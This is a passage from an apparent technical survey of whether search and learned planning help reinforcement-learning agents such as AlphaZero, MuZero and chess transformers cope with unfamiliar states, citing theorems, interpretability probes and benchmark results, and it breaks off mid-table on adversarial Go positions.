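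A second theorem shows that a network with unlimited capacity can generalise wrongly to unvisited states. Suppose the learner receives the exact optimal Q-values in every state it visits and fits them with an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, choosing the fit with the smallest weights. It still needs exponentially many visits to achieve 99% of the best return. The fit to n visits uses at most 32n + 1 units, so it has too few bends between the visited states to follow the alternating digits.

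### Trading memory for lookahead

An agent can also try every sequence of k actions before it moves and score the final states with a value function. Dong and colleagues proved that a value function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for perfect play, fewer by a factor of 2^k. Their proof uses a crude value function that gives a high score to states with a 1 in each of the k places ending at place H, and 0 to all others. The agent can fill exactly those places with 1s in k steps, and trying every sequence finds the one that does.

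| Steps of lookahead, H = 20 | Pieces needed | Action sequences to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,097,152 | 1 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

The product of the two numbers is the same in every row, so brute-force lookahead can reduce memory only by increasing time by the same factor. A more selective search could do better.

To find out how unusual such worlds are, they generated 1,000 worlds at random, each with ten steps, two actions and rules made of at most four straight segments. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When they made the rules zigzag more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the worlds.

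In one of these zigzag worlds, the best policy had 765 pieces and the optimal Q-function had about 40,000. DQN, a standard method that trains a network to predict Q-values, fell far short of the best return even with 16,384 hidden units and a million runs. It came close to the best return when it used a learned model to look three steps ahead at test time. Dong and colleagues attribute DQN's shortfall to the network's limited capacity. However, 16,384 units can produce 16,385 pieces, which is too few for the exact Q-function but more than enough for the best policy, so the problem may lie partly in how DQN learns.

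Dong and colleagues then added four steps of lookahead, again only at test time, to trained agents that control simulated robots. This considerably improved a humanoid's performance but helped simpler robots little. Sixteen steps worked badly, probably because errors in the learned model build up. In other tasks, including one in which a robot hand turns a cube, lookahead helped agents that had little data but did not help once the model-free agent had trained for long enough. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they found no realistic task with an optimal Q-function too complex for a large enough network to represent. Their theorem shows that search can be necessary for a network of limited size, but their robot experiments provide little evidence that it often is.

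### What extra layers change

The impossibility result applies to networks with a fixed number of layers. A network with L hidden layers of d units each can produce up to (d + 1)^L pieces. By that count, three layers of 127 units or seven layers of 7 units are enough for H = 20.

The count is only an upper limit, but a network can easily produce the right pieces in this world. A layer with a few units can double s and drop the whole-number part, except in a narrow range around the jump. After 20 such layers, the twenty-first binary digit comes first, and the network can read off the best action. A recurrent network could do this by applying a single layer 20 times. Either network would compute the best policy by applying the world's rule internally.

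A network that can represent such a solution may not learn it in training. Dong and colleagues tried an architecture that repeats the lookahead calculation inside the network and found it hard to train, even in their toy world.

### Rules, policies and values

Counting straight pieces makes sense only for piecewise linear functions. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses the size of logic circuits instead. In its simplest example, the state is a string of n bits, an action flips any two of them, and the agent gets a reward when every bit is 0. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute these rules. The value function needs a much larger circuit, because the agent can reach the reward only from a state with an even number of 1s, and a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs exponential size to tell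 even from odd.

This doesn't make acting hard, because the agent only has to flip two 1s at a time, and a small circuit can find them. Zhu and colleagues also proved their result for a much broader family of worlds, but Feng and Zhong point out that ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions in that family too (*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

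Feng and Zhong constructed a world where the best policy is hard to represent. The state contains a logical formula with n variables. The agent can give up at once for a reward of ½, or set the variables one by one and receive 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The best first action depends on whether any setting makes the formula true, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the rules of this world, but it cannot represent the best policy unless two complexity classes that almost everyone believes to be different are the same.

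Search can be slow here too, because every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. With 50 variables, trying all of the roughly 10¹⁵ settings would take 36 years at a million per second. Extra layers let a network solve the world of binary digits, but they are not known to help with 3-SAT.

In another of Feng and Zhong's worlds, the rules and the best policy are simple and only the value function is hard to represent. They suggest that the rules are usually easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. For four simulated robots, networks trained to copy each of the three made the smallest errors on the rules, larger ones on the policy and the largest on the value function, whatever the size of the network. The data came from states that a trained agent visits, so the ranking may differ in unfamiliar states. Dong and colleagues note that it can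 also reverse if part of the world behaves in a complicated way but doesn't affect reward. Where the ranking holds, an AlphaZero-style search has the exact rules but must learn the value function, which is the hardest of the three to represent.

### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. The network applies three layers three times before each action and carries its internal state over to the next step. It has no explicit model of the game and no search procedure.

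After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had not seen before, which came from the same generator as the training levels. Guez and colleagues also tested it on levels with seven boxes, although every training level had four, and its performance fell by only 3.5%. The drop was 18.5% for a smaller version and 34% for an earlier agent that rolls out imagined futures in a learned model. This is good evidence that a trained policy can carry over to a harder kind of state than any it met in training.

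The network also did better with more time before acting. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in a similar agent, this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time on medium levels.

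Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels, but it took longer. A larger network of the same family solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours.

Behaviour alone cannot show that the network plans, since a large set of good rules of thumb might produce the same results. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on such an agent's internal activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes performed far better with the activations as input than with the board itself. Together, the predictions form a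 route for each box that extends to the end of the level.

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They then added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, alongside results for random vectors of similar size.

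| Change to the plan | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. The plans also become more accurate while the agent stands still, and the agent begins to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the plans appear. The agent seems to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once, and to drop a route that turns out to be blocked. Dropping blocked routes is the closest of these abilities to comparing futures, but the evidence for it consists of individual examples.

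Bush and colleagues show the agent forming plans in unfamiliar levels, such as when there are extra boxes, when walls appear or vanish, and even when the agent itself is missing from the board, but they give no success rate for these examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plans in a similar network to particular parts of it, many of which directly represent a tendency to move in one direction, either soon or later in the level.

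The network's plans are about boxes and targets, and it receives no information about reward when it acts. Like the mouse whose cheese has moved, it would presumably keep planning routes to the targets if someone started rewarding it for pushing boxes off them.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero passes each position through its 15 layers once, so it cannot use more computation on a difficult position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether it computes future moves within that pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not.

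Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a copy with one small change that altered the best move, then replaced the activations for a single square in the first run with those from the second. If the output changed a lot, the original activations for that square held information the network needed.

The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the player's own next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Doing the same to any other square would take it no lower than about 37%, except for the square the first move lands on and the square Jenner and colleagues had altered. They also found a single connection that passes information from the later move's square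 back to the first move's. Setting this connection's value to zero, one of about 1.5 million such values, would take 50% down to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also read that later move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025) extended these tests in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but the extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

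Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so their results show that it exists but not how often the network relies on it. They also left out every puzzle the network gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on the puzzles described earlier, in which the network's inner layers favour the right move but its final output does not. They concluded that learned priors override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a working form of search and still follow its learned priors. This is a particular concern in unvisited states, where those priors are most likely to be wrong.

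Researchers have found simpler planning in language models. To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the word that follows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) identified internal features that do this in the Qwen-3 models and showed that altering them affects the choice. These features were seldom active in the smaller models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for plans formed at a line break in several models, comparing what probes could read with what changed the output under activation patching. Only Gemma-3-27B used information stored at the line break to determine what came later, so reading a plan from a network with a probe is weak evidence that the network acts on it.

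## Whether search repairs a network's errors in changed environments

If an environment changes after training, the search still uses the network's outdated outputs. The error may be in the prior, the value function or the model. Some researchers give the search an exact simulator of the new environment, so that only the prior and the value function are wrong. Others use a learned model, which may also be wrong.

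### Mazes with moved gaps

Tamassia and Böhmer trained each AlphaZero agent on a single 8 × 8 maze, with a reward only at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and two horizontal walls with one gap each lie between them. In one training maze the upper gap is on the left and the lower gap is on the right, and in the other these positions are swapped. After training, they moved the gaps and gave the search an exact simulator of the new maze, but left the network unchanged. The network's only input is the agent's row and column, which cannot show that the maze has changed.

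The hardest test was to train on one of these mazes and test on the other, which reverses the route. Standard AlphaZero did badly there, and larger search budgets barely helped. Replacing its exploration bonus with a plain bonus that ignores the prior improved the results in some mazes where only one gap had moved. It did not fix the search in the reversed mazes, so the main fault there was probably in the value function.

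A wrong value estimate can keep a search on a blocked route even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose the agent is just above where the lower gap used to be. This square was close to the goal in the old maze, so the value network still gives it 0.7, but gives a square on the new route only 0.4. The simulator correctly shows that moving down leaves the agent where it is. But bumping into the wall has no penalty, and the new leaf is the same square, so the network returns 0.7 again, discounted once to 0.665. The discounted value at the end of the path falls below 0.4 only after 11 bumps in a row. The search backs up averages, which fall more slowly. If each simulation adds one more bump, the average drops below 0.4 after 24 simulations.

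The agent can also move back and forth between neighbouring squares that the network overrates, and the search has to gradually lower its estimate of each one in the same way. Meanwhile, the correct route looks worse with every step towards the new gap, because in the old maze those steps led away from the goal.

Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search. They set the exploration constant to 0, so that each simulation follows the path with the highest current estimate and the tree grows deep quickly. They kept the relevant part of the tree after each real move. They also blocked loops by removing any move that returns to a square already on the path. With all three changes, the agent played almost perfectly in every altered maze, even with a small search budget.

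They then undid the changes one at a time in the reversed mazes. Setting the exploration constant to 1 lowered the score a lot with small budgets but less with large ones. Building a new tree for every move lowered it more, though this effect also shrank as the budget grew. Allowing loops brought the score close to zero at every budget they tried.

To test whether a much larger tree would let the agent escape, it was placed between the walls of a reversed maze and built a tree of 512 nodes. Without loop blocking, the search kept planning towards the right-hand side, where the gap used to be, and never explored beyond the wall. With loop blocking, it reached the goal many times and used most of its nodes on routes there. The maze has only 64 squares, so listing every reachable square would have found the goal with an eighth of the nodes and no network.

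This fits Turner's description of search better than Gwern's. The simulator had the true reward, but the search followed the old value function. Loop blocking fixed this by adding a fact the network had not learned, namely that returning to the same square never helps in a deterministic maze. The fix is harder to apply where states never repeat exactly, and Tamassia and Böhmer suggest treating states as the same if they are close enough.

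### When more simulations do help

In a simple board game, a larger search budget repaired many more of the errors. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) used a 7 × 7 board with a brick blocking one square. Players try to get four in a row, and the first player can force a win wherever the brick is. They trained AlphaZero with the brick in the centre and then moved the brick. The network receives the brick's position as an input, but that input never varied in training.

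AlphaZero's opponent was a minimax program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with hand-written rules. AlphaZero won all 100 games as first player when the brick was in the centre, even without search. With the brick on one other square, it lost all 100 games with no search, with 100 simulations and with 1,000. The games in each match were probably very similar, so a second test, with ten games for each of the 49 possible brick positions, is more informative.

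| Brick positions in training | Games won with 100 simulations | Games won with 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Increasing the number of simulations from 100 to 1,000 recovered most of the performance lost by training with a single brick position, but it raised the time per move from six seconds to 55. Adding two more training positions recovered even more and kept the time per move at six seconds.

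A plain tree search with random playouts has no network that could be out of date, and it scored the same with the brick in either place. However, with 10,000 simulations it won only 51 of 100 games as first player against the minimax program. The trained network was therefore much better than plain search in the game it was trained on, but much worse after one small change to that game.

### Keeping or discarding an outdated network

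An agent with an exact simulator could respond to a change by ignoring its old network. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, tested this option and a compromise. They run a plain tree search in the updated simulator, and then choose the action with the highest mixture of old and new estimates:

$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,G(s,a)$$

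Q_old comes from a network trained before the change, and G is the average return the new search found. Unlike in AlphaZero, the old network does not affect the search itself, and an error in Q_old changes an action's final score by at most α times that error.

Pettet and colleagues proved that the mixture picks the best action if

$$\alpha\,\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\,\delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\psi$$

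where ε is the largest error in the old values, δ is the largest error in the search's estimates, and ψ is the gap between the best action and the next best. They also bound ε by how much the environment's transition probabilities have changed, but the bound is very loose. In one of their tests no return exceeds 1, yet with a discount factor of 0.99 the bound on the error comes to 13,200.

That test was Frozen Lake, in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. The agents trained on ice where every move went as intended. Pettet and colleagues then made the ice slippery, so that some moves went sideways. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they increased gravity from its normal 9.8 m/s². In Lunar Lander, they added wind. The table gives average scores.

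| Test | Old network alone | Plain search | AlphaZero | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 83% of moves as intended | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Frozen Lake, 33% as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cart Pole, gravity 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, gravity 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Lunar Lander, strongest wind | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

On very slippery ice, AlphaZero did no better than the old network alone, although its simulator included the new ice and a plain search with the same simulator did well. Part of the reason may be the exploration constant, which Pettet and colleagues set to 50. When no return exceeds 1, a constant that large keeps the visit counts close to the network's prior unless the search runs thousands of simulations. The failure may therefore come from the prior as much as from the value function.

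In Cart Pole, AlphaZero did much better than either the old network alone or plain search, so an outdated network can still usefully guide search. The Lunar Lander result is weak evidence about the effect of wind, because AlphaZero scored −286 even without wind, so its network had evidently never learned the task.

The mixture did well partly because Pettet and colleagues chose α after the change, by trying several values in the updated simulator. This took about 80 seconds, compared with nearly nine hours to retrain AlphaZero. With α at 0 or 1, the mixture is plain search or the old network, and in Lunar Lander it matched the old network. The mixture therefore had an advantage over AlphaZero, because complete trial runs with true reward determined how much weight to give the network.

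### How search finds a value function's mistakes

An early study of MuZero found that search could fail in familiar environments too. Hamrick and colleagues trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. Some variants used the full search only to compute training targets, some only to choose actions while collecting data, and some for both. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0% is a random network and 100% is the full MuZero.

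| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; one-step lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Collecting training data | 66.7% |
| Training targets and collecting data | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and acting after training | 100% |

By this measure, search at decision time added only the last tenth. It was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, but made little difference in most other tasks. The agents were scored in the environments they had trained in, where the policy network had already learned from the search.

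Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the tree search of trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at the root before looking any deeper and does not use the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator and so had no model error. In Sokoban, five simulations let the search try each of the five actions once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest value. The agent performed much worse this way than by following the prior alone.

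The value function is least accurate for actions the agent seldom takes, so a search that compares all actions by value will often choose one whose value is overestimated. Suppose the best of five actions is worth 0.7, and the value function is accurate there because the agent usually takes it. The other four are each worth 0.5, but their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. At least one of the four will then look better than the best action about 69% of the time. Monte Carlo tree search largely avoids this problem because the prior steers it away from those four actions.

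In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found with simulated robots that search can even make this problem worse during training. MR.Q learns a model but normally acts from a policy network. When they had it choose actions with a three-step search instead, its scores fell on most tasks. TD-MPC2, a similar method designed for search, did better with search than without it on most robot tasks in one benchmark, although its model was about as accurate as MR.Q's.

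Chang and colleagues traced the difference to overestimated values. In training, the search chose the actions that went into the data, but the value function's targets were calculated as if the policy network would choose the next action. The targets therefore depended on values for actions the agent had rarely tried, and errors in those values went uncorrected. To fix this, they trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both in training and in the search. The ten estimates tended to differ where the agent had little data, so taking the lowest made the estimate cautious there.

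| Benchmark | No search | Search | Search with the lowest of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The cautious search did much better than no search on the humanoid tasks and about as well on the other two benchmarks. The only other changes were minor ones to the training settings, so much of the apparent failure of search came from errors in the values it compared.

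A search that samples plans at random can fail even with a perfect model and value function. Chang and colleagues describe a chain where, at each step, one of ten actions continues along the chain and the other nine make reward unreachable. A search that samples 1,000 random three-step plans has a 63% chance of finding one that stays on the chain. With ten-step plans, the chance falls to one in ten million. An agent that looked one step ahead and used the value function would choose the correct action every time.

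### Learned models away from familiar behaviour

A search with a learned model can also go wrong because the model predicts the future wrongly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the environment gave, in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were very accurate for short sequences that the agent would choose, and the errors grew with length. Among sequences of the same length, errors were larger for those the agent was less likely to choose.

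The model also evaluated better policies inaccurately. When He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies, the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Search is supposed to find actions better than those the agent already takes, but the model has little data on such actions.

To test how well the learned model could support search by itself, researchers replaced the prior with equal probabilities and the value network with random playouts inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than when it used the real environment instead of the learned model. In Breakout, it never beat the policy network.

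Besides saving time, the prior can lead a search to futures with smaller prediction errors, as He and colleagues found in Cart Pole when they compared searches with and without it. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It recommends keeping the search close to the behaviour that produced the data, because the improvement its bound guarantees shrinks as the search moves away. This is good advice in familiar states, but in an unvisited state the best action may be one the agent has rarely taken.

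Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, and tested it on mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, more search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. With the real simulator, search helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and scores did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. That later fall must come from errors in the prior and the value function, since the simulator makes none. Even at its best, search with the simulator left the agents far below the level they could have reached by training on the new mazes.

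Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search does not help much in a new maze if the prior and value function do not generalise to it, and that the agent may not need search if they do.

### A case where planning generalises better

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained six methods on recordings of an agent moving at random through 5 to 40 mazes, then tested them on mazes with new layouts. Five of the methods train a policy. The sixth, PLDM, trains only a model, which it uses before each action to search for the sequence of moves that brings the agent closest to the goal. Every method could reach 100% success on a single fixed maze. On new layouts, only PLDM succeeded reliably, even after training on just five mazes, and its lead grew as the layouts became less like the training mazes.

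PLDM has no prior or value function that could go out of date. It measures progress by the distance between the predicted state and the goal in the model's internal representation. Its model was probably also easier to transfer to new mazes than a policy, because the effect of pushing against a wall is the same in every maze, while the best direction to move depends on the whole layout. PLDM's data came from random movement and so covered many actions that no good policy would choose, whereas MuZero's model learned from the agent's own increasingly narrow play.

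Sobal and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one with the mouse behind a closed door. The agent's world had two rooms joined by a door, and they removed every recording in which the agent went through the door. PLDM's success rate fell from 80% to 34%. The success rates of four of the five trained policies fell from 86–96% to 8–26%, while the fifth, HILP, stayed at 100%. HILP learns a map in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and trains a policy to move in any direction on that map. A trained policy can therefore beat search even on a route it has never taken, if it has learned the right structure.

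Search had a clearer advantage when the task changed. Sobal and colleagues asked the agent to avoid a pursuer instead of reaching a goal. They only had to reverse the sign of the distance in PLDM's search, and for HILP they reversed the direction it was told to move in. PLDM escaped more often than HILP. The other four policies could not attempt the task because they can only be given a place to reach. However, PLDM took about 100 times as long to run as the trained policies, and it was the weakest of the six methods when given plentiful, good data in a familiar environment.

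### Correcting the model during use

A model that generalises well can still be wrong about something new. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, point out that events such as contact between objects may occur only under behaviour missing from the training data, so good results on standard tests can hide serious errors. Running more simulations cannot reveal such an error, because they all use the same model. To find it, the agent has to act and compare what happens with what the model predicted.

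*AdaJEPA* (2026) slightly adjusts the agent's model after every few moves to reduce its prediction error on the latest observations, then plans again. In a maze where the dynamics had changed, planning with the old model failed, but planning with the updated model brought the agent back to the goal. The agent needs no reward for these updates because it can compare each predicted state with the one it observes after moving. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) studies the same problem when the change in dynamics is permanent and the agent never sees its score.

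However, a model can correctly predict the result of every move the agent makes and still lead it to choose the wrong moves. If the mouse's model contains a nonexistent wall between C and the cheese at F, the mouse stays away from that wall. The model's predictions about the moves the mouse does make are all correct, so training on them never removes the error.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, therefore add a second aim to the update:

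$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_k\,L_{\text{plan}}$$

L_pred is the model's error on recent observations. L_plan measures how far from the goal the search's candidate plans would end up, according to the model. Reducing L_plan makes the model more optimistic about reaching the goal, and the weight α_k grows with each round of planning. A mouse with this model would be more likely to try the way from C to F. If a wall really blocked the way, the next observation would correct the model.

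Mete and colleagues tested this on tasks such as pushing objects and navigating a maze, after changing the images, the shapes of objects or the physics. When they updated only the part of the model that predicts the next state, *AdaJEPA*'s objective raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points compared with the old model, and the optimistic objective raised it by 13.5. The optimistic objective did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. But in a two-room navigation task with distorted images, both kinds of update made the agent worse.

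The optimism here and the caution of Chang and colleagues apply to different errors, so they need not conflict. If an agent overestimates the value of an action it is about to take, the outcome will soon expose the error. In MR.Q, the search did not take the overestimated actions, so no new data corrected their values.

### Which errors more search removes

The experiments can be sorted by which part was wrong.

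| Source of the error | Effect of more search | Evidence | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Removes it, after a delay that grows as the prior falls | Some mazes with one moved gap | A bonus that ignores the prior |
| Value function, with the end of the game within reach | Often removes it | Brick tic-tac-toe, from 28% to 74% of games | More varied training |
| Value function, with true reward out of the search's reach | Little, and it can do harm | Reversed mazes; breadth-first search in MuZero | Loop blocking; cautious values |
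| Model | None, and it can do harm | MuZero in Lunar Lander and Breakout | Wider training data; new observations |

The evidence is clearer for some rows of the table than for others. It is clearest for the model, because He et al. and Hamrick et al. ran the same agents with the learned model and with the real environment. In brick tic-tac-toe and on the slippery ice, the prior and the value function were both out of date, and the experiments did not separate their effects.

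The remedies also conflict. Weakening the prior lets a search find a good action that the network rates as unlikely, but it also leads the search to actions for which the value function and the model are least accurate. An agent in an unvisited state would need to know which part is wrong before choosing a remedy.

A model error is the easiest to notice, since a single real move can expose it, but a value error can be very hard to detect from within the search. In front of the closed gap, the value network gives 0.7 and looking one step ahead gives 0.665, a difference of only 0.035. With a discount factor of 0.95, however, a discrepancy of 0.035 at every step is compatible with an error of 0.035/(1 − 0.95) = 0.7, which is the network's entire estimate.

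## Unfamiliar positions in chess and Go

In the altered mazes, a search with a perfect simulator could still run into a wall because its value function was outdated. The networks in those tests were small, while the chess and Go networks tested since then have learned from hundreds of millions of positions. To find positions still unfamiliar to such networks, researchers have removed some kinds of position from the training data, shuffled the pieces at the start of the game, and trained opponents to steer games into unusual positions.

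### Chess positions removed from training

For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with 270 million weights, the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest, to predict Stockfish's best move in about 525 million positions from human games. The network assigns a probability to every possible move and plays the most probable one without searching. Nothing forces that move to be legal.

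The training data excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than usual, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions made up 0.43% of the original data and arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and turned into another piece. The tests used the excluded types of position, the shuffled starting positions of the variant Chess960, and artificial boards on which White has up to four rooks and 15 knights.

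| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

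The network still followed the rules in the unfamiliar puzzles, making only four illegal moves in 1,000. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, one that was shielding its own king. It made no illegal moves in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pin.

The network's ability to choose good moves carried over less evenly. On unfamiliar puzzles, its agreement with Stockfish fell by less than three points. It fully solved 54.7% of them, down from 58.8%, even though they were slightly shorter. In game positions, its agreement with Stockfish nearly halved. Some of that fall may be harmless, because a player with three queens usually has many ways to win, whereas a puzzle has only one good move. But in ordinary positions with at least ten legal moves, the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 94% of the time, and with extra pieces this fell to 43%. Ties between winning moves probably don't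 explain all of that drop.

On the boards full of knights and rooks, the network did about as well as choosing at random from 50 legal moves.

The network often fell back on standard opening moves in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order that is the same for both players. In 72% of these starting positions, it opened by pushing its d-pawn or c-pawn, both standard first moves in ordinary chess. Stockfish chose these moves in only 28%, and varied its first move much more according to where the pieces stood.

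### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five versions of Stockfish, one at each of its five lowest skill levels, which add noise to its search. Each pair played 100 games. The tournaments covered standard chess, Chess960 and Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. In Horde, Black wins by capturing all the pawns, and White wins by checkmate.

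| Game | Network's place out of six | Score | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Third | 61% | 99.9% |
| Chess960 | Fifth | 36% | 99.4% |
| Horde | Sixth | 15% | 96.0% |

In the tournaments, the network's Elo rating relative to each of the five Stockfish versions was between 224 and 253 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. A drop of 240 points turns an even match into one where the network scores 20%. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network's difficulties were not limited to the first few moves.

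Horde changes the goal as well as the position. Ordinary Stockfish could not play it, because it searches for checkmate and White has no king. Mészáros and colleagues replaced it with Fairy-Stockfish, which has the rules of Horde built in. The network had no input through which it could receive the new goal, but it still won 76 of its 500 games, 45 as Black and 31 as White. Capturing undefended pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could win some games as Black without representing the new goal.

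On the website Lichess, the same network appeared to play Chess960 as well as standard chess. Its rating was 1550 in fast games of standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, give or take about 50 points each. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays both games the same way, by searching for the best move, while people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. If so, shuffling the pieces would handicap the network's human opponents about as much as the network.

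This is plausible, but the opponents differed too much to test it. The network's opponents were people in 14% of its standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and other programs in the rest. Their average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Lichess also rates the two games separately, so a rating of 1550 may not indicate the same strength in both. The tournaments are better evidence because the network faced the same five opponents in standard chess and Chess960.

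An earlier result agrees with those of the tournaments. Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest network, with nine million weights, in Chess960 games on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was 1539, compared with 2054 in standard chess. They concluded that the distribution shift was too large for their networks to handle. They tested only the smallest network in Chess960, so we don't know how much rating a larger one would have lost.

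None of these comparisons isolates the effect of search. Stockfish differs from the networks in how it evaluates positions and how its designers built it, as well as in searching. To isolate search, an experimenter would run one network with and without it, on the same ordinary and unfamiliar positions, and calculate

$$(S_u - N_u) - (S_o - N_o)$$

where S is the score with search, N is the score of the network alone, and u and o stand for unfamiliar and ordinary positions. Suppose the network alone scores 60% on ordinary positions and 36% on unfamiliar ones. If search raises these to 80% and 76%, it adds 20 points in ordinary positions and 40 in unfamiliar ones, so it makes up for most of what the network lost. If search raises them to 80% and 56%, it adds 20 points in both, and the whole cost of unfamiliarity remains.

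### Adding meaningless stones to a Go board

Running one network with different amounts of search is easier in Go, because the strongest public program, KataGo, works like AlphaZero and anyone can download it. Examining the network without search is also useful, because search can hide the network's faults, as Grupen (2023) found with AlphaZero's policy and value networks in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*.

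Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and added one or two stones inside territory that one side already controlled. Stones added there should change neither the best move nor the likely winner. The researchers looked for altered positions in which KataGo switched from a good move to one that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The table gives the share of games that contained at least one such position.

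| KataGo's simulations per move | With one added stone | With up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
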